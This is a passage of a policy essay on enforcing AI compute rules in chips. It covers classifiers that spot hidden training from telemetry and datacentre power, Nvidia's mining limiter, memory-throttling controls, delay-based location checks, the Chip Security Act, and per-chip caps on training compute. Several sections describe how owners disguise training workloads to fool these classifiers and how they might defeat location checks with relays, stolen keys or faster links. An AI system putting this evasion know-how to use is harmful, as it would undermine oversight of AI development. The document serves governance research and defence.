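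Serving a finished model needs only the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates corrections, and an optimiser update, which applies them, so it uses about three times as much energy as serving for the same number of tokens. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a physical limit on how well anyone can hide training. But the limit applies per token, and a power reading doesn't show how many tokens were processed. Training on one million tokens uses about as much energy as serving three million.

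Strictly speaking, a rule about the kind of job also fails the two-situations test. Researchers sometimes run a backward pass without changing the model, for example to find which words in a prompt most influenced its answer. Suppose a chip runs a backward pass and sends the results to a server, which either plots them or uses them to update the model. The chip has the same state, keys and inputs in both cases, but only the second is training. A regulator could avoid the problem by treating every backward pass as training. This stricter rule is of the kind Schneider analysed and would probably stop little lawful work.

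Even that rule requires the chip to recognise a backward pass. The chip receives unlabelled multiplications, and a backward pass uses the same type of multiplication as a forward pass. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the kind of job from physical measurements.

### Recognising training on one chip

Policy papers usually cite a result based on job records in the MIT Supercloud Dataset. According to Ansari, classifiers trained on such records identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. They used the whole cluster's power consumption and network traffic, as well as each server's memory traffic and how busy its accelerators were. The people running those jobs had no reason to hide them. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against users who had a reason to hide their jobs, and three studies have since begun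 to do so.

Rahman and Tajdari published a classifier in June 2026 that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and PCIe traffic, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. The classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When they trained it on eight of the chip models and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, it was more than 99 per cent accurate.

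They then ran five rounds in which they disguised training workloads and retrained the classifier to detect them, using 20 families of disguise in all. In the last round, the evader could examine the classifier's inner workings, and its disguises escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time before the classifier was retrained. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had seen before, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the training hidden by similar, unseen disguises.

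Rahman and Tajdari call that last round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. The owner of a chip with a built-in classifier is already close to that position, because they can run a disguised workload, see whether the chip stops, and try again as often as necessary. A sealed chip also can't receive a retrained classifier, so the 94 per cent figure is a better guide to its long-term reliability than the figures after retraining.

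The classifier also mistook other work for training about 3 per cent of the time. If these errors were spread evenly over its 30-second samples, a chip that stopped at every alarm would interrupt lawful work about every 16 minutes. The chip could wait for several alarms in a row before stopping, but it would then miss short stretches of training.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured one signal in much finer detail, using a current probe clamped around the power cable of a single H200. They recorded five-second samples, at ten million readings a second, of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training is the optimiser update, when the chip draws less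 power because it spends much of the time waiting for memory.

They also tested four ways of disguising training. For each disguise, they used a classifier trained on examples of the other three. For three of the disguises, it caught at least 99 per cent of the hidden training. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent once the researchers added a rule that looks for the dip in power during the update. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a disguised run would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time, an overhead comparable to that of splitting a run.

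Gargiulo and Kulp put the probe outside the chip because software the owner controls reads the built-in sensors and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari address the same weakness by requiring sensor readings that the owner cannot alter, a signed channel that carries them to the regulator, and a start-up check on the monitoring software. A chip that classifies its own work and stops by itself needs no such channel, because the readings never leave it. This removes one opportunity for forgery, but it also lets the owner try to fool the classifier any number of times.

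### Signals that need a whole cluster

Training is easier to recognise in a large cluster because the chips work in sync. They all compute, then all exchange gradients, so their power draw rises and falls together about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in the electricity use of an entire data centre. The rhythm drifts because overheated chips and congested links change the length of each training step, so Kimpson et al. tracked it with a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

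In simulated five-minute recordings, the method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without it. That rate would produce about three false alarms over the 288 recordings in a day, so Kimpson and colleagues also combined the evidence from a whole day and allowed a false alarm in only one run in a thousand. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid training well. Its most effective form hid 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but the day-long test still caught 87 per cent of the runs. In a test on a language model with only 30 million weights, a developer using this disguise needed 93 per cent more compute to get the same quality. The penalty for a frontier run could be quite different.

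The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, so they generated the power data with a mathematical model. They based the training part on published measurements, but they devised the serving part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. They also point out that the meter detects a repeating schedule, whether or not the work is training. A scientific program with a similar cycle or a server that processes prompts in large batches could set it off.

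A single chip can measure only part of this signal. When one A100 trained alone at full load, the rhythm changed its power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. A chip in a large run would record a deeper dip in its own power while it waited for the others, but the dip does not show how many others there are. A meter on the building's supply also records a clearer signal than a meter on one chip, because it measures the chips' combined power. The synchronised swings of 10,000 chips add up to 10,000 times the swing of one, while their unrelated fluctuations add up to only about 100 times those of a single chip.

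Rahman and Tajdari also found training on several chips harder to hide. Their classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on servers with up to eight accelerators. They attribute this partly to the distinctive traffic between accelerators over NVLink, although none of their nine readings measures that traffic directly.

Some evidence about a job therefore exists only outside a single chip, including the cluster's total power, its total network traffic and the number of chips running in sync. Linked chips could pool their readings, but they would still lack readings from chips outside the group, and anyone reading the building's power meter would be an outside party.

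### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold a mass-market chip that slowed down when it detected a particular kind of work. In early 2021 graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned money by computing huge numbers of hashes, the same sort of fingerprint that secure boot uses. In February, Nvidia announced that the software driver for its new RTX 3060 card would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about 50 per cent (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The announcement did not name the attributes. Nvidia would also sell separate cards for miners, without display outputs. The limit did not affect cards it had already sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*.

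The limit combined changes to the chip, the card's start-up firmware and the driver, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* reports that Nvidia called the connection between the three a "secure handshake". The limit failed within weeks without being attacked, when Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a driver in March that lacked the complete limiting code. Two German technology sites installed it and found that the card mined at full speed, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*.

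Nvidia replied that the driver contained internal development code by mistake and removed the file from its website, but people already had copies. A check for genuine software would not have blocked the driver, because it was a genuine Nvidia release, just as secure boot accepts validly signed firmware with a bug. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that Nvidia later restored the limit in another driver. Miners eventually got around the limit with their own software, and Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

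Nvidia wanted to get cards to gamers, but the rule in the card depended only on the algorithm. A gamer who mined for a few hours at night got the same reduction in mining speed as a company with a warehouse full of cards, while a speculator who bought cards to resell was unaffected.

Mining was also much easier to detect than AI training would be. Every Ethereum miner had to compute the same function, because the rest of the network would reject any other result. AI developers can change the structure of a model, the number of tokens per step and the order of the work, and still get a useful model. Game developers had no reason to use Ethereum's function, so false alarms should have been rare, whereas AI training and serving share most of their operations. Each card could also mine alone, so it held all the evidence needed to detect mining.

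A similar penalty would also do little to stop a developer who wants a particular model, because a developer whose chips ran at half speed could use twice as many. Miners depend on a profit margin, so halving a card's output could make it a bad investment for them.

### Slowing one kind of work

The more recent *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a more selective penalty, using controls that slow AI work and leave most other work alone. The Princeton team tested the controls in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor.

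Their method depends on the two phases of serving a language model. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which involves large matrices and a lot of arithmetic on each number the chip fetches. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends more of its time waiting for data. The researchers compared ten ways of restricting the chip's memory system and chose four. Three act on the cache, a fast memory that all the chip's cores share, and the fourth acts on the small memory inside each core.

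| Control at its strongest setting | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reduced to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay increased eightfold | 3% | 80% |
| Rate of cache responses reduced to one-eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Access to each core's memory reduced to one-eighth | 63% | 17% |

The settings are adjustable, so an authority could impose a mild slowdown when the evidence is weak. Each control would need at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, a negligible number on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Of the three controls with measured response times, the slowest took about 80,000 clock cycles to have its full effect, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

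Ma and colleagues also tested six non-AI programs, including scientific simulations and graphics. These lost much less speed than the language model, except for one simulation that also relies heavily on the memory inside each core. Switching off some of the cores instead slowed nearly every program. These results come from a simulator, and nobody has yet built the controls into a chip.

The controls do not detect anything. Ma and colleagues treat detection as a separate problem and suggest two possible sources for the order to slow down. One is a classifier on the chip that judges the AI model's behaviour, which would require a better understanding of what happens inside neural networks. The other is a signed command from a trusted authority, which the owner could try to block. Their main concern is an AI system that misbehaves while an honest person is running it, and that person would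 have no reason to block the command, but an owner who wants to break a compute rule does.

A manufacturer could avoid the need for a trigger by leaving a control on permanently. A chip with its cache fixed at one-eighth of its full size would generate answers at nearly full speed but process prompts, a step called prefill, at a fifth of full speed. People who submit long documents would wait five times as long for the model to process them. Training would probably slow down too, because its matrices resemble those of prefill, although the study did not test training. If it slowed by the same factor, a developer would need five times as many chips to train a model in the same time.

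A classifier on the chip could also trigger the slowdown. With Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3 per cent and an 80 per cent slowdown at each alarm, lawful work would lose about 2.4 per cent of its speed, which is less than Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept if regulation required it. The classifier would still be weak against an owner who can practise evading it on the chip.

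### One program, two data sets

Suppose a program trains a small model to predict the last column of a table from the other columns. A hospital legally runs it on patient records to predict who will miss an appointment, and a government agency illegally runs it on a register of citizens to predict who will vote for the opposition. If both tables have a million rows and twenty columns, the chip performs the same operations in the same order, sends the same amount of data and draws almost the same power for both jobs. Even a perfect classifier of workload type would label both jobs as training.

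The chip can examine the numbers it receives, but the column headings can stay on the owner's server. A 1 in the last column may mean a missed appointment or a vote for the opposition. Two real tables would almost never match exactly, but they could, and then the chip would have the same state, keys and inputs in both situations. A rule about purpose therefore fails the two-situations test.

A chip that looked for forbidden data would need some feature that forbidden tables have and permitted ones lack, but the owner decides how to turn the data into numbers and could deliberately remove that feature. The same is true of text, because a language model receives each token as a number and learns equally well however the tokens are numbered. A filter on the chip might catch an owner who had made no effort to hide the data's subject, but it would have to read everybody's data to do so.

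Sometimes a chip could not determine a workload's purpose even with a perfect analysis of its data. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a thief exploit them. The program, the training data and the finished weights may be the same for both. The difference appears only when somebody acts on the model's answers, which may come from another chip a year after training. The owner may not have decided how to use the model by the time training ends.

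A regulator could make the rule enforceable by approving each job in advance. It would sign a hash of the permitted table, and the chip would train only on tables with a valid signature. The chip would run the hospital's job and block the agency's, as long as their tables differed. But every owner would have to disclose its data to the regulator, and the chip would be enforcing the regulator's judgement of that data. The approval would also not cover what the owner did with the finished model.

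## Geographic location

A rule about location looks easier to enforce than a rule about purpose, because an owner can change the data to disguise what a computation is for, but not which country the chip is in. Smugglers have sent chips to China through other countries despite American export controls. A chip that could not run in China would be worth little to them.

A sealed chip cannot enforce a rule about location. An H100 in a rack in Malaysia would hold the same keys, receive the same bytes and multiply the same matrices if that rack were in Shenzhen, China, with the same server, software and data. Firmware that stops the chip in Shenzhen would therefore also stop it in Malaysia. Even if the chip somehow had its coordinates, it would need a current list of forbidden countries, which governments change over time.

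The two places do differ physically, and a sensor might detect the difference, provided the owner cannot fake its reading.

### Signals that a sensor could pick up

A chip that used the Global Positioning System (GPS) to find its location would often still depend on its owner, even though the US government runs the satellites. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that GPS signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls, so the chip would need an antenna that the owner installs. It also says that GPS is not secure enough against faked signals. In 2024 *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed protection against such faking as an open research question.

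Signing satellite signals would prevent a chip's owner from forging them, but not from relaying real signals received elsewhere. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites and solves for four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error. If an antenna in Malaysia feeds a chip in Shenzhen, every signal arrives late by the same amount. The receiver's calculation treats this delay as clock error and gives the antenna's position.

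Network addresses are even easier to change. Regional registries assign blocks of internet addresses to network operators, and public databases list a likely country for each block. An accelerator usually has no internet address of its own, so it would have to get one from the server, which runs the owner's software. The owner can also send the server's traffic through a network in another country.

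Grid operators control the frequency of mains power, which is 50 hertz in China and 60 hertz in the United States. But Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also use 50 hertz, so a frequency reading cannot distinguish them from China. Each grid's frequency also drifts slightly in its own pattern, which could identify the grid, but only by comparison with a recording that a sealed chip does not have. The mains frequency also does not reach the chip directly, because the server's power supplies convert the current first. The owner can also use backup-power equipment to generate any frequency.

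A motion sensor inside a protective enclosure is harder to fool, since nobody can move a chip without accelerating it. But the chip's position has to be calculated from the measured acceleration, and any error grows over time. An uncorrected error of one ten-thousandth of gravitational acceleration puts the calculated position off by about 6 km after an hour and 3,700 km after a day.

A chip could use the sensor more modestly, by locking itself if anyone moves it after installation. This would disable a rack taken out of an approved data centre, but also one whose owner lawfully moved it to a new building. It would not stop smugglers who divert chips in transit, before any approved customer has installed them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that investigators have found this to be the typical route.

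### Distance from delay

Satellite signals fail partly because a chip that only listens cannot tell how far a signal has travelled through the owner's equipment. Delay-based location verification avoids this by timing a question and its answer. It uses landmark servers, which are computers at known locations that the regulator trusts. One check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, the challenge, and starts a clock.
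2. The chip signs the number with the private key that the factory stored in it and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The landmark multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of the signal, which gives the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

Light in glass fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds (ms), the greatest distance is

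200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The nearest large piece of Chinese territory to Singapore is Hainan Island, about 2,000 km away. The table shows which reply times, measured from a landmark in Singapore, would prove that a chip is not on Hainan. It also gives the limit for a signal at the full speed of light, because radio links come close to that speed.

| Round trip | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance at full speed of light | Is Hainan ruled out? |
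|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Yes |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | No |

A chip in Kuala Lumpur could reply to a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away, in 3 ms over a straight fibre. Cables bend and routers take time, so the real figure might be 6 ms, which would still show that the chip is within 600 km. If the chip needs a millisecond to sign its reply, the limit grows by another 100 km. These delays matter much more near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 ms to show that a chip in the city is outside China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reasonably describes the method's precision as relatively low, but low precision is enough for a chip in Malaysia.

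The method is cheap compared with the chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, was the first to work it out in detail. The institute estimates that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million, and that a network of 100 to 500 landmarks, at about $25,000 each, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have tried a rudimentary version on H100s, using Google Cloud servers as landmarks.

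### Relays and faster cables

An owner can put relays between the landmark and the chip, but they can only add delay, which makes the chip look farther away. Suppose the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, and the owner has a relay next door to the Singapore landmark. The relay receives the challenge number almost at once, but it has no key to sign it with, so it must send the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. That round trip takes at least 26 ms by fibre. The chip cannot sign in advance because the number does not exist until the landmark picks it.

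This guarantee holds for a limit on distance but not for an estimate of distance. O'Gara and colleagues describe ways to estimate a chip's position from delays, for example by comparing them with past delays to each landmark and choosing the region that fits best. They regard these network methods as a complement to other checks, not as sufficient alone. An owner who adds delay on the route to one landmark can move the estimate, because the method assumes that a longer delay means a longer distance. A regulator can avoid this by using only limits, where each reply shows only that the chip is within a circle around a landmark, and the chip must be inside all the circles.

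Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that owners could also shorten reply times with private fibre lines and fast links to disguise a chip's location. Such a line avoids the detours and queues of the ordinary internet, so a landmark that had calibrated its distances on ordinary traffic would underestimate how far away the chip is. But no line can carry a signal faster than light, so a regulator who suspects radio links can calculate with the full speed of light, which increases the distance limits by half.

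### What the method assumes

The calculation locates the key that signed the reply. If an attacker extracts the key from a chip, a computer beside the landmark can answer for it while the chip works elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their first version re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. However, a location check must reject imitations, which is harder than recognising a chip whose owner cooperates. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* relies on better physical protection of the key, which would make the result much more trustworthy than it is with today's chips.

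The landmark also has to be where the regulator believes it is, keep accurate time and choose unpredictable numbers. An attacker who controls a landmark can report any delay. Avellar and Grunewald suggest dense networks of landmarks near countries with a high risk of smuggling, and a central register of where each chip belongs.

The register is necessary because some chips never reply. A chip cannot reply while it is in a crate or if its owner keeps it off the internet, so a landmark receives no reply whether the chip is in a warehouse in Penang or a secret data centre in China. Somebody has to keep a list of the chips that should be replying and decide how long they may go without doing so. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method gives little information about chips between export and installation.

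Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that doesn't require the chip to do anything. The regulator picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The speed of freight limits how far away the chips could have been. A parcel can cross a continent in that time, so they would require owners to use established carriers, which makes it harder to send a chip from an unapproved place. They expect little disruption, since data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45 per cent of chips a year in one American fleet of 1,056.

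Signed replies have an advantage over inspection visits because a non-working replica cannot sign a random number. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers to satisfy inspectors after the real servers had gone.

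### Why location needs live contact

In the scheme described so far, only the landmark obtains the chip's location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes the reverse, in which the device sends the challenge, times the landmark's signed reply and calculates its own distance, potentially without identifying itself. The device could then certify that it is in an allowed area without revealing where. Firmware could also use the result directly, for example to keep the chip from working unless a landmark in Singapore replied within 10 ms.

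This version is better for privacy because nobody has to collect the locations of chips, but it relies on different assumptions. The landmark's key must stay secret, and the chip's own clock must be accurate, since a clock running at half speed would halve the calculated distance.

But either version requires live contact, so a signed message that the owner delivers by hand cannot replace it. If the reply takes an hour to arrive, light could have travelled 360 million km each way in fibre, so the delay does not rule out any location on Earth. A statement with no challenge in it is even worse, because the owner can hold it back and deliver it later, as with a signed date.

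Someone could move the chip after a successful check, so the firmware would have to repeat the check at every start and at intervals while the chip runs. With an hourly check, a chip moved without losing power could work for at most an hour before it stopped. A network failure of more than an hour would also stop the lawful owner's chips, the same false refusal that Moses's cash machine makes when it loses its connection to the bank.

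A regulator could tolerate longer failures by checking locations only occasionally and withholding the next offline licence from any chip that failed a check. The chip would then enforce only the licence, leaving the regulator to enforce the location rule.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a regulator would not need to know where strong flexHEG devices are, because it could trust them to enforce their rules anywhere. This works for a rule that is the same everywhere, such as a cap on operations, but not for an export ban, which depends on the country the device is in.

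### Staying close to a partner

A chip can enforce a weaker rule without a server or regulator, by working only near a particular device. The factory stores the public key of a small beacon in the chip. At every start, and regularly afterwards, the chip sends the beacon a random number and requires a signed reply within, say, a tenth of a millisecond. A reply in that time means the beacon is at most 10 km away by fibre, or 15 km by radio. The rule passes the two-situations test, because a chip whose beacon replies in time receives a different input from one whose beacon does not.

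The rule ties the chip to the beacon, not to a country. A thief who takes one accelerator out of a server gets nothing useful, but a smuggler can pack the beacon in the same crate. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into data-centre racks. Adding a beacon to a shipment of 10,000 chips would be easy. The chips and the beacon together have the same state and inputs in Malaysia as in Shenzhen, so they cannot determine the country either.

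Someone other than the owner has to fix the beacon in place to tie the pair to a location. An inspector could install it in the approved building and switch on a motion sensor that erases its key if anyone moves it. The sensor suits a beacon better than an accelerator because a beacon has no reason to move once installed. The scheme would use outside information only once for each building, and after that visit the chips would need no server, register or further outside messages. A landmark this close can also give a much more precise location than one across the internet, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes. The chips would still depend on the inspector's honesty and on the beacon's battery and enclosure, and accidentally triggering the sensor would stop every chip in the building.

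### The Chip Security Act

Proposed US legislation relies on chips reporting their location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a matching bill on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have required chipmakers to build location verification into advanced chips within 180 days of its becoming law. Critics objected that major chip design changes take two to three years. Petrie replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

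The text has since become much looser. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version offered in June for the annual defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Replies to a landmark would qualify, but so would regular on-site audits, or statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. It could also settle who must act when a chip does not reply, by requiring a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries.

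The June text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or any check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. Under this law, a chip would respond to checks, and officials would decide how to act on the results.

The bill moved closer to passing on 3 December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chair and the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed, approved its inclusion in the final defence bill. Eastland's anonymous sources said the text had changed little, but negotiators had not yet published it. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

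### Objections from industry and from China

The chip industry has opposed the bill mainly on feasibility. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, and other trade groups called for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association described the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, one of the sponsors, says Nvidia's own staff told him that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He says the company put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to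 develop".

The prototype supports Foster on the narrow point, since timing a signed reply requires no new invention. It does not answer the harder question of whether the method works against a well-funded smuggler with physical access to the chips. Cost is a weak objection, since CSET found in September 2026 that the signal-based option was the cheapest of those the bill allows, according to Infobae.

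Foreign customers' trust is a more serious concern for Nvidia. In 2025, after the bill appeared, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. Nvidia replied that they contain no kill switches or backdoors, and argued that both are a bad idea. Transformer points out that delay-based verification needs neither, which is true if the chip only answers a landmark. But a chip that stopped working when it failed a location check would have something close to a kill switch, and whoever ran the landmarks could turn the chip off by not replying. China's question is therefore reasonable for any scheme in which the chip enforces the rule.

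Transformer also reports the argument that tracking could push buyers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although these were still far behind in quality and scale in 2025.

### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional service that lets customers monitor their accelerators across data centres. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, a program on the server streams readings such as how busy the chips are, their power draw and the state of their links to a service that Nvidia runs. The service also uses attestation to check the chips' integrity. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a way to estimate chips' locations from communication delays with its own servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips.

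On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify which chips these companies have and where, for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, at most a few per cent of Epoch AI's count of the world's AI hardware. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a customer who does not comply.

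Fleet Intelligence depends on live contact and the customer's cooperation, because the program runs on a server that the customer controls. A signed reply still protects the chip's identity against forgery, but the customer can switch the program off. Nvidia would then have to treat the missing replies as a warning and send someone to look. The data stream that identifies a chip also carries readings of its work, so location checks can grow into broader monitoring.

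Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. The diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", he said, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Regular signed replies would help because they come from the chip itself, no matter how many companies have resold it.

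Location checks would not prevent remote use of chips, another problem that Scott raised at the hearing. He referred to reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A chip in Singapore that serves a customer in Shanghai correctly passes every location check. Its owner can forward the customer's data from a local server, so the chip receives the same inputs as it would if the customer were next door. Congress has put remote access into a separate measure in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, and the Commerce Department issued its own rule on it in November.

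## How closely per-chip rules can approximate a training threshold

A sealed chip can check its firmware, count its operations, recognise a fixed group of partners and limit what it sends to everyone else. It cannot determine a run's size or purpose, or which country the chip is in. A manufacturer could build rules based on all four abilities into one chip, and together they might approximate a training threshold closely enough to be useful. How close they come depends on the limits the manufacturer sets and how much lawful work it is willing to block.

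### A composite rule for a sealed chip

Suppose the factory gives every H100 the following rules, none of which needs a message after the sale:

- The chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer signed, so the owner cannot remove the other rules.
- It exchanges data at full speed only with the 15 other members of its set. Sixteen H100s is the cluster size above which Scher and colleagues would require registration.
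- It sends just under 1 KB/s to anything outside the set. This is one chip's share of the 1 Mbit/s that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* works out for a group of 128. The whole set gets 125 kilobits per second (kbit/s). Incoming data has no limit, so the owner can load a model quickly.
- It stops permanently after 6.25 × 10^22 FLOP, so 16 chips together stop at 10^24.

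The fixed set contributes most to the approximation because it limits how fast one group of chips can accumulate operations. The table shows how long sets of different sizes take to reach the threshold at full use and 16-bit speed. The GB200 rack is a cabinet of 72 newer Nvidia accelerators that work as one unit. Its speed and memory figures come from Rahman.

| Set | Speed (FLOP/s) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Largest model in memory, at 2 bytes per weight |
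|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1.6 × 10^16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | 640 billion weights |
| 128 H100s | 1.3 × 10^17 | 91 days | 2.5 years | 25 years | 5 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 1.62 × 10^17 | 71 days | 2 years | 20 years | 7 trillion |
| 3,200 H100s | 3.2 × 10^18 | 3.7 days | 37 days | 1 year | 128 trillion |

The table is also about right for 8-bit training at half use, because the extra speed of 8-bit numbers roughly offsets the lower use. Rahman's figures for smaller runs imply that the chips reach about 40 per cent of their top 8-bit speed. At that rate, 16 H100s would need 2.5 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Even at their top 8-bit speed, they would need one year.

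### How long a developer will wait

Nobody starts a training run that takes 200 years. Rahman borrows a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

*T* = 1 ÷ (*g_H* + *g_S* + *g_I*)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, of the efficiency of training methods, and of spending. When they are high, a developer who waits for better chips, better methods and more money soon overtakes one who started early. Chip performance per dollar currently grows 1.37-fold a year, the efficiency of methods threefold and spending on the largest runs 3.5-fold. As continuous rates these are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, so *T* is 0.375 years, or 4.5 months. Under a treaty that slowed these rates to 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year, *T* would be 740 days.

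These two limits determine a cluster size for each threshold. The last column gives the largest number of H100s that could run nonstop for five years without reaching the threshold.

| Threshold | H100s needed to finish in 4.5 months | H100s needed to finish in 740 days | Largest set that stays below it for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 85 | 16 | 6 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 850 | 160 | 64 |
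| 10^26 FLOP | 8,500 | 1,600 | 640 |

All these figures assume full use at 16-bit speed. At the highest threshold, the composite allows a wide range of set sizes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that serving a large model efficiently may take around 128 chips, and a central run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 1,600. A manufacturer could pick a set size between the two, and even a set of 640 chips would never reach the threshold alone.

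At 10^24 FLOP, the set sizes suited to serving overlap with those that can train to the threshold. A set of 128 H100s, a size suited to serving, can pass that threshold in three months. A GB200 rack can serve a model with 7 trillion weights, but it can also complete a training run at the EU's threshold in two years. No limit on set size would allow the rack's lawful use for serving while preventing that training run.

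The lifetime cap on each chip, which has to equal the threshold divided by the number of chips in the set, matters only for the lowest threshold. Without a cap, sixteen H100s would perform 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in five years, which exceeds the 10^24 FLOP threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues but not the threshold in either of the laws in force. With the cap, they stop after two years of full-speed work, and the owner loses the other three years of use. The factory could instead slow each chip to 40 per cent of its speed, which keeps the set at 10^24 FLOP over five years, but every lawful job would then take two and a half times as long from the first day.

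### The lawful work it refuses

Under the laws in force, the composite's largest error would be to refuse lawful frontier training. The EU and California regulate runs above their thresholds but do not ban them. A chip's state is the same whether or not its owner has filed the required reports, so the composite would turn a duty to report into a ban. It suits only an actual ban, such as the one in the treaty draft.

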